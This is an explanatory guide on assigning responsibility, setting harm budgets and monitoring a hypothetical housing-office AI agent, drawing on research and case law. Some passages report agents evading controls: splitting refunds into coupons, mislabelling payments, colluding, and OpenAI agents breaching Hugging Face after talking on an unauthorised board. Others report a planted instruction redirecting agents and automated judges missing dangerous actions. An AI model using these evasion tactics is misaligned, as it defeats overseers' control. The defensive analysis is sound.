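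The housing agent's model probably doesn't retrain itself while it works, but nobody can predict its answer to every file, so the argument still partly applies. Matthias also considers having an expert check every result, but rejects this for his example of software that detects lung cancer, which is meant for places without an expert. He adds that if every machine could have an expert to control it, nobody would need the machine. The housing office has caseworkers, but too few to redo 2,000 applications.

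*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes a different failure, in which people blame someone who had little control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator for a crucial water level, so the operators relied on readings from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the backup pumps. Early news coverage blamed human error, although the plant's managers had known for weeks about problems with a clogged pipe and had chosen to keep the reactor running. Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but she argues that blaming them alone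 hides the part played by designers, managers and regulators.

A caseworker with four minutes per file is in a similar position. If the screen shows the income figure from the agent but not the payslips, the caseworker's signature makes it look as if a person made the decision, and the caseworker will get the blame if the figure is wrong.

### Is the gap a failure of assignment?

Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, sorts philosophers into those who doubt that the responsibility gap exists, those who accept it but see little reason to worry, and those who find it worrying. *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020) takes the first position.

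In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener argues that AI leaves too many responsible people, not too few. In his account, people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against it, even if they did nothing wrong. His example is a lorry driver who kills a child through sheer bad luck and still owes the family an explanation and an acknowledgement of his part in the death. If the lorry drives itself, its engineers, testers and users may all have contributed to the accident and had duties to prevent it. The practical difficulty is dealing with so many answerable people.

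If Kiener is right, the gap exists because the housing office hasn't decided who must answer to a family, although plenty of people there could. Matthias leaves some room for this reply. He concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without properly advertising their dangers. By the same reasoning, the director who puts an unpredictable agent in charge of rent support can answer for that choice even if they didn't foresee any particular refusal.

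A defender of Matthias could object that this simply makes the director a crumple zone. That is a good objection to punishing her for an error she couldn't have prevented, but a weaker one to requiring her to explain the error, correct it and compensate the family, which she has the power to do.

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) claims to prove that accountability is impossible under formally specified conditions. Even if the proof is sound, it applies only where those conditions hold, and operators have some choice over how they set up their agents.

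Assigning responsibility becomes harder when agents deal with each other. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) argues that when agents trigger one another's behaviour, responsibility spreads across owners, users and designers. It also says that current agents lack foundations for accountability such as verifiable identity and reliable authentication. The housing agent's scope bans sub-agents, but a landlord may still use an agent to answer the office's emails.

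### Do reviewers correct automated advice?

Naming a reviewer helps only if that person can find mistakes. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested this with 27 radiologists, who each rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
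|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports a more hopeful result from a field study of a child-abuse hotline in the United States, where a technical fault sometimes caused the software to show incorrect risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. One possible reason is that they had other information about the family. The study does not show that they caught every error.

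People who supervise agents often have to watch a long series of actions instead of judging one recommendation. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that new users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have replaced routine approvals with closer attention to the steps most likely to need correction. But the figures don't show how many errors users missed, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the product. Programmers can also run the code and see it fail, whereas a caseworker who approves a wrongful refusal may never learn of the mistake.

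These studies suggest that the housing office should show caseworkers the original documents and, at least in a sample of cases, have them record their own decision before they see the agent's.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims case at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline tried to avoid responsibility for its chatbot. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the chatbot told Moffatt that travellers could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already flown. Its answer linked to a page that said the opposite. Moffatt bought flights to Toronto and back and applied for the refund within a week of the first booking, but Air Canada refused to pay. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

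Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He ruled that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. He also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the website against another. He ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

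Business Law Today notes that the tribunal's ruling is not a court decision, but calls the case a helpful reminder that companies remain liable for their AI tools. The dispute was also about a false statement rather than an action the chatbot took, though the same reasoning could extend to the housing agent's letters. The tribunal decided only that the airline had to pay, and an operator still has to decide which of its employees must keep the agent's answers accurate.

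### How the law divides the duties

The EU's AI Act divides duties by role. The table lists the main duties for a high-risk agent, as Gardhouse and colleagues describe them, applied to the housing office.

| Role | In the example | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The company that trained the model | Give those who build on the model the information they need to comply; assess and reduce systemic risks if the model is among the most advanced |
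| System provider | The vendor that built the agent | Manage risks; design the agent so that people can understand, override and stop it |
| Deployer | The housing office | Follow the instructions; assign competent, trained people with authority to oversee the agent; monitor it and suspend use if risks arise |

As a public body, the office would also have to assess the agent's effect on fundamental rights before using it. The assessment would include the office's arrangements for internal governance and complaints. A caseworker has no separate role under the Act and oversees the agent on the office's behalf. Deployers' duties do not apply to people who use an agent for purely personal purposes. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as this one until December 2027.

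An office may also become the system provider, and take on the heavier duties, if it changes a general-purpose agent's intended purpose to deciding benefit applications. The original provider must then help with documents, known limitations and access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not adapt the system for high-risk use. The office should check for such a clause before buying the agent.

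Gardhouse and colleagues find two important weaknesses in this division. The vendor has to design oversight measures and describe them to the office, but the Act doesn't clearly require the office to implement them. The companies that make an agent's tools, such as an email service, may fall outside all three roles, in which case the office and its vendor have to rely on contracts with those companies.

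Gardhouse and colleagues note that California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act cover only large developers. Neither law would determine which caseworker at the housing office should answer to a family.

### Measures of responsibility

The office can use five measures to see whether its staff still make the decisions assigned to them.

| Measure | How to obtain it | How it can mislead |
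|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions with a named owner who can explain them | Ask the owners of 50 random decisions to explain them from the documents, without the agent's notes | An owner may invent a reason afterwards |
| Review time | Record the time between opening a file and signing the decision | A file may stay open over lunch |
| Override rate | Count the recommendations that caseworkers change | A low rate can mean a good agent or absent review |
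| Share of planted errors caught | Add test files with wrong recommendations to the queue | The planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones |
| Share of cases staff could handle without the agent | Have caseworkers decide a sample unaided, then compare their speed with the hours available | The sample may include only the most experienced staff |

For the last measure, suppose the office has only two full-time caseworkers, who could decide about 670 of the month's 2,000 applications without the agent. If they got 90% of those right, they would decide about 600 correctly, or 30% of the total. Such an office would find it hard to switch off a faulty agent. An applicant's right to a human review also gives little protection if the reviewers can no longer work out the answer themselves.

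### What a 1% override rate means

Suppose caseworkers override 5 of an agent's 500 recommendations in a month, or 1%. That rate could mean that the agent is wrong in 1% of cases and the caseworkers catch every error, or that it is wrong in 10% of cases and they catch one error in ten.

To distinguish these possibilities, the office adds 20 test files with wrong recommendations to the queue and leaves them out of the override rate. The caseworkers catch 6, or 30%. If they catch real errors equally often, and all five overrides were correct:

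real errors = correct overrides ÷ share of planted errors caught = 5 ÷ 0.30 ≈ 17

The caseworkers therefore missed about 12 real errors, and the agent was wrong in about 3.3% of the cases it passed to them. If they had caught 19 of the 20 planted errors, the same five overrides would suggest only about five real errors in total.

Twenty files give only a rough estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the share caught runs from about 12% to 54%, which corresponds to between 9 and 42 real errors. Caseworkers who catch half of all errors would still catch 6 or fewer of 20 about 6% of the time. If the office got the same result three months in a row, with 18 of 60 caught, the interval would narrow to about 19% to 43%, and the office could be fairly confident that the caseworkers were missing most errors.

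A high score can also be misleading, because a caseworker who rejected every recommendation would catch every planted error. The office should therefore have a second caseworker check a sample of overrides.

The planted errors should resemble mistakes the office has found through appeals and random checks, such as an agent treating a monthly payslip as a weekly one. Staff can copy real files, change the identifying details and have the software block any resulting letter or payment. The office should tell caseworkers that it plants errors, without saying which files contain them. Some caseworkers may then review more carefully, so the score would overstate how well they normally review.

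Managers shouldn't use the results to punish individuals. With four caseworkers, each would see only five planted errors a month, too few to judge anyone fairly. If the whole team misses most of them, the more likely causes are too little time or a screen that hides the payslips, and managers can fix both.

### A responsibility record for the housing office

The scope of autonomy sets out what the agent may do, while a responsibility record lists who answers for the results and what power that person has. In this illustrative record, the office would add a name, phone number and deputy for each post.

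| Matter | Who answers for it | What that person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Routine decisions by the agent | Rent-support manager | Reverse a decision; stop the agent from deciding that type of case |
| Cases passed to a caseworker | The caseworker who signs | See every document; take more time; reject a recommendation without writing more than an acceptance requires |
| Review conditions | Rent-support manager | Set caseloads; change the review screen; hire or train staff |
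| The agent's instructions | Policy lead | Change them after running the test cases again |
| Faults in the vendor's software | Contract manager | Demand logs and repairs by a deadline in the contract |
| Any harm not listed above, or disputed between the others | Director of housing | Apologise, compensate the family and order an investigation |

The record also names who may restart the agent after a pause.

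The last row ensures that a family always has someone to contact, even when nobody foresaw the harm. The row on review conditions is meant to prevent a moral crumple zone, where blame falls on a person who had little control over the outcome. If a caseworker approves a wrongful refusal after four minutes because the manager set a target of 15 files an hour, the manager has to answer for that target. The director should accept an entry in the record only if the person named has the powers listed beside it.

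Any change that moves a type of decision from a person to the agent should require the director's written approval, even when it looks like a technical adjustment. For example, the office counts a case as routine only if the income is at least 10% above or below the limit for support. If someone reduced that margin to 5%, the agent might decide another 120 cases a month that caseworkers decide now, but the record would still list routine cases under the agent and the rest under caseworkers.

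The same approval should cover changes that leave a caseworker's name on the decision but remove the caseworker's means to disagree, such as cutting the time for each file from 30 minutes to four or hiding the original documents. The rent-support manager may propose these changes but shouldn't approve them alone, because the manager's budget benefits from the time saved. The director should see the latest results for planted errors and the number of cases that would move before deciding. If the director approves the change, the office should update the record the same day so that a family who calls the next morning reaches the person now responsible for the decision.

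## Setting budgets and charging actions against them

The responsibility record lists the person who answers for each harm. The office also has to decide how much harm the agent may cause before that person must step in. It can set a hard limit, which allows no breaches; a permitted rate, such as a disclosure in 0.5% of cases; or a budget, such as ten disclosures a month regardless of the number of cases.

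### Which harms suit which limit

A hard limit suits a harm that is serious even if it happens only once, that nobody can undo, and that software or a caseworker can recognise before the agent acts. Emailing a tenant's diagnosis to their landlord meets all three conditions.

Zero tolerance works badly for errors that nobody can fully prevent. If the housing agent made an inappropriate disclosure in 0.5% of cases and had to stop each time, it would stop once every 200 cases on average, or about every two working days. Staff would start to treat the stops as routine, and families would have to wait each time.

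A permitted rate suits errors that the office can only estimate from a sample, such as wrongful refusals. But the number of errors it permits grows with the workload. At 0.5%, the agent harms 10 people in 2,000 cases and 20 people in 4,000, yet the reported rate stays the same. An overall rate can also hide a recent run of errors. After 20,000 cases without a disclosure, the agent could make 100 disclosures in a row and its overall rate would still be just under 0.5%. The adaptive penalty described earlier has the same weakness.

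A budget suits smaller harms that add up, such as minor disclosures or repeated requests for documents. But with a budget of ten disclosures per calendar month, the agent could make ten on 31 January and ten more on 1 February, when the count resets. Applying the limit to any 30 consecutive days prevents this.

### Does a budget license wrongs?

People usually set a budget expecting to use it, so a budget for privacy breaches or discrimination sounds like permission to commit them. If the budget lets an agent expose ten applicants' records, the first applicant still has the same right to privacy as the eleventh. Similarly, an office that refused a woman because of her birthplace could not defend itself by saying it had refused only four applicants for that reason that month.

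A defender of budgets can reply that the budget only determines when the agent must stop. A hospital that closes a ward after three infections does not regard the first two as acceptable. The housing office would still have to tell the person affected by each disclosure, correct what it can and compensate her where appropriate. Without a budget, the agent would still make mistakes, but nobody would have agreed in advance how many should stop it.

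This reply is convincing for accidental errors that the office can find and repair, but it fails when no remedy exists. An apology does not protect a woman whose address the agent has sent to a violent former partner, so this kind of disclosure needs a hard limit.

It also fails if the office can't tell whom it has harmed. In the earlier language example, even if an investigation found the gap unfair, nobody could tell from the statistics which 50 of the 150 refusals were the additional ones. To keep its promise to remedy every instance, the office would have to reopen all 150, which would take 75 hours at half an hour each.

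Finally, the office should not leave a known cause of error unfixed because it still has budget left. If a faulty letter template exposes phone numbers, the office should fix it by a set date even if it has used only three of its ten allowed disclosures. Any further disclosure from that template after the date should stop the agent. Unused allowance should also expire each month, so that the office can't save it to cover more errors later.

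An office could not defend any allowance for discrimination. It can choose how large an unexplained gap between groups must be to trigger an investigation, but it should not set a number of discriminatory decisions to tolerate.

### The irreversibility budget

A budget is most useful if software can refuse an action before the harm occurs. Mohammadi, whose simulated purchasing agents appeared earlier, proposes an "irreversibility budget" that works this way. It charges each action for its residual loss, the loss that remains after refunds, repairs and other recovery.

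Nobody knows that loss in advance, so the system charges an amount that the real loss should stay below with a chosen probability, such as 95%. In the simulation, the company recovers 75% of an order's value on average and loses 25%. In one order out of 20, however, it loses more than 52%, so the system charges 52%. A $15,000 order therefore uses $7,800 of the budget, although the average loss on such an order is $3,750.

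The same method works for harms that people don't measure in money. Suppose a request for one more document delays a family's decision by 4 days on average, but by more than 15 days in one case out of 20. At 95% confidence, the housing office would charge 15 days against the budget for each document requested.

Before the agent acts, the system reserves the charge in three ledgers, one each for the agent, the workflow it belongs to and the whole organisation. The action can proceed only if every ledger satisfies:

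amount reserved + amount already spent + new charge ≤ budget

The table shows an illustrative action with a charge of 2.

| Ledger | Budget | Reserved or spent | With the new charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 10 | 7 | 9 |
| Workflow | 30 | 26 | 28 |
| Organisation | 60 | 59 | 61 |

The charge fits within the first two ledgers but would exceed the organisation's limit, so the system denies the action or passes it to a person. It checks all three ledgers and reserves the charge in each in a single operation, which prevents two agents from spending the same remaining amount. If the action goes ahead, the system confirms the charge. If the agent cancels the action, or the company later recovers the loss, the system returns the amount to the budget.

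When a person approves an urgent action after a denial, the system records the charge in a separate, audited allowance for exceptions and leaves the budget unchanged. A reviewer can then see how much extra risk people accepted and who accepted it.

### What the simulation found

When each order was only checked separately, losses from the 50 purchasing agents averaged 2.4 times their shared limit of $250,000. Ten agents stayed within the limit, but losses reached 9.7 times the limit with 200 agents and 48 times with 1,000. With the irreversibility budget, none of 300 runs exceeded the limit, and losses averaged about 0.48 times the limit regardless of the number of agents. The average was this low because the system charged 52% of each order to the budget, while the company lost only about 25%.

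Mohammadi also tested a circuit breaker, which stops all the agents once observed losses reach the limit. With instant observation, losses ended at 1.03 times the limit, because the breaker acts only after the last order has gone through. When observation was delayed by the full length of the buying rush, losses reached 2.2 times the limit, almost as bad as with no shared control.

This result matters for the housing office because much of its accounting would work like a breaker. Software can charge for a document request in advance, but not for an inappropriate disclosure, because it should block any email in which it recognises one. The office learns of the disclosures that the software misses later, from reviewers and complaints. It should therefore stop the agent before the number of known disclosures reaches the number it will tolerate. If reviewers usually find half of the disclosures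 within the month and the office will tolerate ten, the agent should stop when they have found five.

The budget improved safety but also held up orders. It let through all the routine orders before the rush but only 14% of the orders during it. Once the agents had used up the budget, routine orders also had to wait for the next period. Allowing up to 50 approved exceptions per period restored the later work to 93% of its normal level and added $75,000 of audited exposure. When one workflow went wrong, keeping a separate ledger for each workflow raised the throughput of another that was working properly from 48% to 89%. The housing office could use such ledgers to keep a fault in its letters to employers from blocking payments to families.

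### When the prices are wrong

The ledger guarantees only that total charges stay within the budget. Actual losses can still exceed it if the charges are too low. When Mohammadi halved the correct charges, losses exceeded the limit in 32% of runs, and the ledger did not show this. When the charges were four times too high, the agents completed only 5% of the proposed purchases by value. He recommends erring on the high side because overcharging at least causes a visible problem. In the housing office, though, that caution would make families wait longer.

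Agents can also lower their charges by misdescribing what they do. When colluding agents labelled final payments as refundable, losses exceeded the limit in 77% of runs. The proposed defence takes the label from a trusted registry of tools and charges any unidentified action at the highest matching rate.

Correlated losses are harder to handle because the basic ledger adds up charges as if each loss were independent. In one test, the event that made all the agents buy also cut the average recovery from 75% to 25%, and losses exceeded the limit in 59% of runs. Raising prices during the rush to buy helped only if the system detected the rush almost immediately. With a delay of a tenth of the rush's length, losses still exceeded the limit in 39% of runs, and with a delay of a fifth, raising prices did no better than leaving them unchanged.

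Shared causes are probably common. In public test records that Mohammadi analysed, a single planted instruction led an average of 84% of agents working on different tasks to take the same external action. Similarly, if a large employer changed the layout of its payslips, the housing agent could misread dozens of files in one morning.

The simulation is good evidence that a shared ledger catches problems that separate checks miss. It is only weak evidence that an office could set the right charges, because Mohammadi built the correct charges into the simulation. Mohammadi calls setting conservative charges that account for shared causes the central open problem. A charge set at 95% confidence also doesn't reflect how bad the outcomes in the remaining 5% of cases can be. Two letters could each carry a charge of 15 days even if the worst outcome is a 16-day delay for one and an eviction for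 the other.

### Insuring each action

Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, borrows from insurance. The system compares each proposed action with a less risky substitute, called the safe default, which a contract fixes in advance:

charge = risk of the action − risk of the safe default

If a cautious estimate of the charge fits the remaining budget, the system issues a permit for that one action. Otherwise it carries out a safe default or asks a person. For a letter to an employer, the safe default might be to save a draft for a caseworker. The permit becomes invalid if the relevant records change. If an applicant uploaded a new payslip after the system had estimated the charge for refusing her application, it would have to estimate the charge again.

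Both proposals charge the budget before the agent acts. Mohammadi returns the charge when the organisation recovers the loss. Chen keeps the whole charge even if no harm follows, and uses the difference between the charge and the actual harm only to help set future charges. Chen's stricter rule suits disclosures, because the recipient still knows the information after the organisation apologises.

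Chen tested the system on three language models that had to clean up a database. With a small budget, the system prevented all losses in 30 runs. With a budget large enough to cover deleting a table that other work depended on, two models deleted it in all five of their runs and the third did so in two of five. A budget permits any action whose charge fits within it, so the office should forbid actions it would never accept rather than charge for them. After a refusal, the models proposed between 1.0 and 2.4 further chargeable actions on average.

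These tests were small and covered databases, refunds and bookings, not social harms. The system does not charge for reading a file, and Chen leaves the question of how to charge for privacy effects to future work.

### How splitting an action evades a count

Suppose a shop's system reviews refunds above $50 but not smaller payments. An agent that can't refund $500 can issue ten $50 coupons instead. Chen found exactly this gap in an early version of the system and closed it by charging for the running total:

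total charge = 1.5 × (total paid − $50), or zero if the total is below $50

The charge for the $500 refund is 1.5 × 450, or 675. The first coupon adds no charge and each later one adds 75, so the charge for ten coupons is also 675. But with a budget of 500, the agent could issue seven coupons, for a total charge of 450, before the eighth exceeded the budget. Chen therefore also calculates the charge for the whole set before allowing the first coupon.

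Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proves that splitting an action into smaller steps never lowers the charge within one account if the charge depends only on the running total. The charge for each step is the difference between the total charge after it and the total charge before it, so the intermediate amounts cancel out. This protection does not automatically extend to a new session, another legal entity, a relabelled action or a second agent. The housing office should therefore keep its totals by applicant and recipient, so they carry over when the agent starts a new session.

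An agent can also evade a count by combining actions. The housing agent's scope allows two document requests per applicant, but the agent could stay within that limit by asking for ten documents in one letter. Charging each document against the budget prevents this.

### Separate accounts, and who sets the prices

A single budget for all harms would let the agent trade one person's interests for another's. Suppose the office allowed 100 points a month and charged 1 point for a document request and 40 for revealing a debt to a landlord. By making 40 fewer requests, the agent could reveal one more tenant's debts and stay within the budget. The families who received fewer letters would benefit, but that tenant would be harmed.

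Mohammadi notes that data exposure and reputational harm, unlike money, are hard to measure in a common unit, and suggests a budget with several separate accounts. An action then has to stay within the limit of every account it affects. The email about the tenant's debts would count in full against both privacy and reputation. Separate accounts can miss a family that suffers several small harms of different kinds, such as three document requests, a minor disclosure and a tactless letter. The office can catch this by listing all charges by applicant and having a caseworker call anyone who appears in several accounts.

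The agent must never set the charges for its own actions, and the vendor shouldn't either, because low charges make its product look more useful. The rent-support manager has a similar conflict of interest. The policy lead could propose the charges, and the director could approve them after hearing from tenants' representatives, who know how much a delay or a disclosure can harm a family. Every few months, someone outside the team should compare the charges with the harm that followed.

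Whoever sets the charges should include the harm of not acting. In one simulation, Chen counts wrongly denied refunds as losses, because otherwise a system that blocked everything would look best. The office also needs enough staff to handle what the agent can't do. In *Beyond Code Generation*, Bhati (2026) proposes limiting agents by the human attention they use as well as by money and risk.

### Limiting the number of steps

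An agent that can't finish a task may keep trying until it does something it shouldn't. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) gives a formula for deciding how long to let it try. At each step, a run can end because the agent completes the task, stops safely or causes an effect outside its scope, or because a monitor stops it. Otherwise the run continues, even if software has just blocked a forbidden attempt.

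A hazard is the probability of such an ending at a given step, provided the run has lasted that long. If the hazards stay constant:

probability of harm within K steps = (e ÷ h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K]

Here e is the hazard of harm and h is the total hazard of all endings, including harm. Setting the probability equal to a tolerance and solving for K gives the step limit:

K = ln(1 − tolerance × h ÷ e) ÷ ln(1 − h), rounded down

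When an application is missing a payslip, the housing agent keeps looking for other ways to confirm the income. Suppose, for illustration, that each step has a 0.1% chance of causing harm and a 1.0% chance of ending the search harmlessly, so h is 1.1%. With a tolerance of 2%, K is ln(0.78) ÷ ln(0.989), or 22.46, so the agent may take 22 steps. Its chance of causing harm by then is 1.96%, and a 23rd step would raise it to 2.04%.

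About 78% of these applications would still be unfinished after 22 steps. If the office had 100 of them a month, caseworkers would receive 78 and need about 39 hours to decide them. Without a limit, the agent would eventually cause harm in e ÷ h, or 9.1%, of cases. A limit might be unnecessary for complete files that the agent finishes quickly. If each step had a 10% chance of ending harmlessly and the same 0.1% chance of harm, the eventual probability of harm would be just under 1%.

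A separate limit for stuck cases makes sense. During a test in 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents had discussed their tasks on an unauthorised message board. Bouke's analysis of OpenAI's report found that tasks no model had ever solved were about 47 times as likely to appear on the board as tasks some model had solved.

A step limit also works better if the agent can give up. In another test that Bouke describes, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, but a configuration error kept it running, and it tried to give up seven more times.

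The formula is more precise than the available data. None of the 102 published evaluations that Bouke reviewed reported everything needed to estimate the hazards. The office would have to estimate them from its own logs, which takes a long time for rare events. If it observed 10 harms in 10,000 steps, the 95% confidence interval for e would run from about 0.05% to 0.18%, and the step limit could be anywhere from 11 to about 50. The hazards may also rise as the agent runs out of legitimate options. To be cautious, the office could start near 11 and raise the limit as its records grow.

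### A budget for the housing agent

The table brings these choices together. All entries are illustrative, and each budget covers any 30 consecutive days.

| Side effect | Limit | Charge | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical details or bank statements sent to a landlord or employer | Hard limit | None | The agent stops sending messages |
| Message about suspected fraud without a named caseworker's approval | Hard limit | None | Software blocks the message |
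| Refusal letter without a case-specific reason | Hard limit | None | A caseworker rewrites the letter before it goes out |
| Type of decision moved from caseworkers to the agent without the director's approval | Hard limit | None | The office reverses the change |
| Other inappropriate disclosures | Budget of 10 points; stop when reviewers have found 5 | 1 for a phone number, 3 for household details | A caseworker approves every outgoing message |
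| Tactless or belittling remarks about an applicant | Budget of 5 points | 1 for each reader | The agent may use only fixed forms |
| Delay from document requests | Budget of 6,000 days | 15 days for each document | A caseworker decides whether to ask for more |
| Unauthorised writes that stay inside the office | Budget of 20 | 1 for each write | The agent may only read records |
| Wrongful refusals | Permitted rate of 4% of refusals, estimated from a random check | None | Caseworkers decide all refusals |
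| Unexplained gap in approval rates between groups | 5 percentage points | None | The policy lead investigates and reopens affected refusals |
| Steps on an application with a missing document | 11 at first, 22 if the office's records support it | 1 for each step | A caseworker takes over the file |
| Caseworker time spent approving exceptions | Budget of 30 hours | Actual time | The agent takes on fewer new cases |

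In the earlier examples, about 10% of the agent's refusals were wrong and approval rates differed by 10 percentage points between applicants born in the country and those born abroad. Under this table, caseworkers would already have taken over all refusals and the policy lead would be investigating the gap. The office could raise both limits to keep the agent running, but the director should have to approve the new limits in writing and explain to tenants' representatives why the higher level of error is acceptable.

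## Choosing monitoring signals and escalation thresholds

A budget can stop the agent in time only if the office quickly learns what the agent has done. In Mohammadi's simulation, a circuit breaker that detected losses late let them reach 2.2 times the limit. The office therefore needs monitoring signals, which are quantities it tracks during operation to detect whether a side effect is occurring or growing. Each signal needs an escalation threshold, the value at which a named person must act or the agent must pause.

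### Signals before, soon after and long after an action

The table sorts the housing office's signals by when they arrive.

| Signal | What it misses | Who can distort it | What silence means |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the action** | | | |
| Recipient is not in the file | The wrong content sent to the right person | Anyone who supplies a false address | The address matched the file, which may be wrong |
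| Nobody can undo the action | Reversible actions that do lasting harm together | A vendor that labels its tool reversible | The tool carried a "reversible" label |
| Message contains a sensitive field | A paraphrase, such as "since she left hospital" | The agent, by rewording | The filter found no listed term |
| **Soon after** | | | |
| Unauthorised writes | Harmful writes within the scope | Whoever can widen the scope | The agent kept to its scope, or logging has failed |
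| Bounced or disputed messages | Letters that reach a stranger who ignores them | Recipients, by disputing accurate letters | Nobody objected |
| **Late** | | | |
| Complaints | People who never learn of the harm or fear reprisals | The office, by hiding the complaint form | Very little |
| Appeals | Wrongful refusals that nobody contests | The office, by writing vague letters | Families accepted the decision or gave up |
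| Audits | Cases outside the sample | A manager who picks the files | It depends on how many files the auditors read |

Software can use the first three signals to prevent a harm, but it can check only the outward features of each action. Complaints come from people who have felt the effect, but they often arrive weeks after anyone could have prevented the harm. An office that relied on only one of these two kinds of signal would miss many harms.

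Some harms produce no signal. Suppose a tenant's file still lists her old landlord's address, and the agent sends him a letter stating her new rent and household size. The address matches the file, the letter isn't returned, the old landlord throws it away, and the tenant never hears of it. Only an auditor who compared the address with the current tenancy agreement would find the disclosure.

A monitor may also report no violations because it is broken. If the logging program crashes, for example, the count of unauthorised writes falls to zero and the agent appears to have improved. To catch this, the office can send a planted breach through each check every morning and treat a missed one as an alarm. *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (2026) similarly instructs an automated reviewer that an empty log from an earlier screening "is not proof of safety" and that the reviewer must check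 the whole run itself.

### How accurate automated judges are

A simple rule can check who a message is addressed to, but not whether a remark in it is belittling. For questions like this, operators increasingly use a judge, a language model that reads the record of an agent's work and labels it safe or unsafe. A judge can flag a harmless action or miss a harmful one.

Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, measured both errors for agents that work with health records. She took 193 correct runs and made 416 copies, each with one mistake, such as the wrong patient, a tenfold dose or a skipped laboratory test. Six open-weight models then judged the originals and the copies separately. The table shows how the models' average results changed as they saw more of each run. The last two columns give the share of faulty copies flagged minus the share of their correct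 originals flagged.

| What the judges saw | Correct runs flagged | Difference when the error left the final answer unchanged | Difference when it changed the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | 54% | −1 point | 0 points |
| Also the agent's actions | 39% | 46 points | 16 points |
| Also the data the record system returned | 7% | 81 points | 68 points |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 6% | 81 points | 59 points |

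Judges that saw only the final answer were useless. Seeing the returned data helped most, but seeing the agent's reasoning made judges worse at detecting that the agent had misreported a value. The housing office should therefore give its judge the payslips but not the agent's explanation of them.

Adding more judges helped little, because they tended to make the same mistakes. The best single judge had a difference of 81 points over all errors, and all six together had about 85. Adding a program with fixed rules helped more. A majority of the judges caught 87% of the errors, and adding the program raised this to 97%. The program caught all 38 skipped laboratory tests, while the benchmark's own grader accepted every one. In the housing office, such a program could check that the agent opened every payslip before refusing an application.

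An overall score can also hide a dangerous weakness. The one judge with medical training, MedGemma 27B, missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, while the other judges missed none. An office should test its judge separately on the errors that most concern the office.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which a language model judges risky actions before they run. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a fast check that errs towards blocking and a slower one that reconsiders whatever the first flagged. Neither sees the agent's own explanations, so a persuasive excuse can't sway the verdict. Anthropic reports that the fast check alone flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real actions by employees' agents and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the slower check cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

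That 17% comes from only 52 dangerous actions, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge had identified the danger but wrongly treated an earlier remark by the user as consent. *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a second-hand summary on besthub.dev, reports much worse figures from a harder test designed to place permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Many of the forbidden actions in that test never reached the judge, because simpler rules had already let them through.

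The table compares these results with others, including three that *AgentDoG* reports for its own benchmark. Some rates for that benchmark follow from the published accuracy figures.

| Judge | Test | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's two checks | Real actions (Anthropic) | 0.4% | 17% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | Deliberately ambiguous tasks (besthub.dev) | 19.8% | 81.0% |
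| Gemma 3 27B | Health records (Ghafouri) | 3% | 15% |
| GPT-5.2 | Whole agent runs (*AgentDoG*) | about 18% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | The same | about 1% | 48.0% |
| LlamaGuard3, built to filter chat | The same | 0% | 93.2% |

The rates depend as much on the test as on the judge, so an office can't use them in its own plans. As with the disclosure checker described earlier, most warnings may be false when harm is rare. Ghafouri calculates that only 25% of her strongest judge's warnings would be correct if 1% of runs contained an error, and 63% if 5% did.

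Some judges make far more errors of one kind than the other. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a comparison with human labels found 112 false alarms and only two misses. An office can correct false alarms by having a person read each alarm, but misses are harder to correct because nobody reads the cases a judge has passed.

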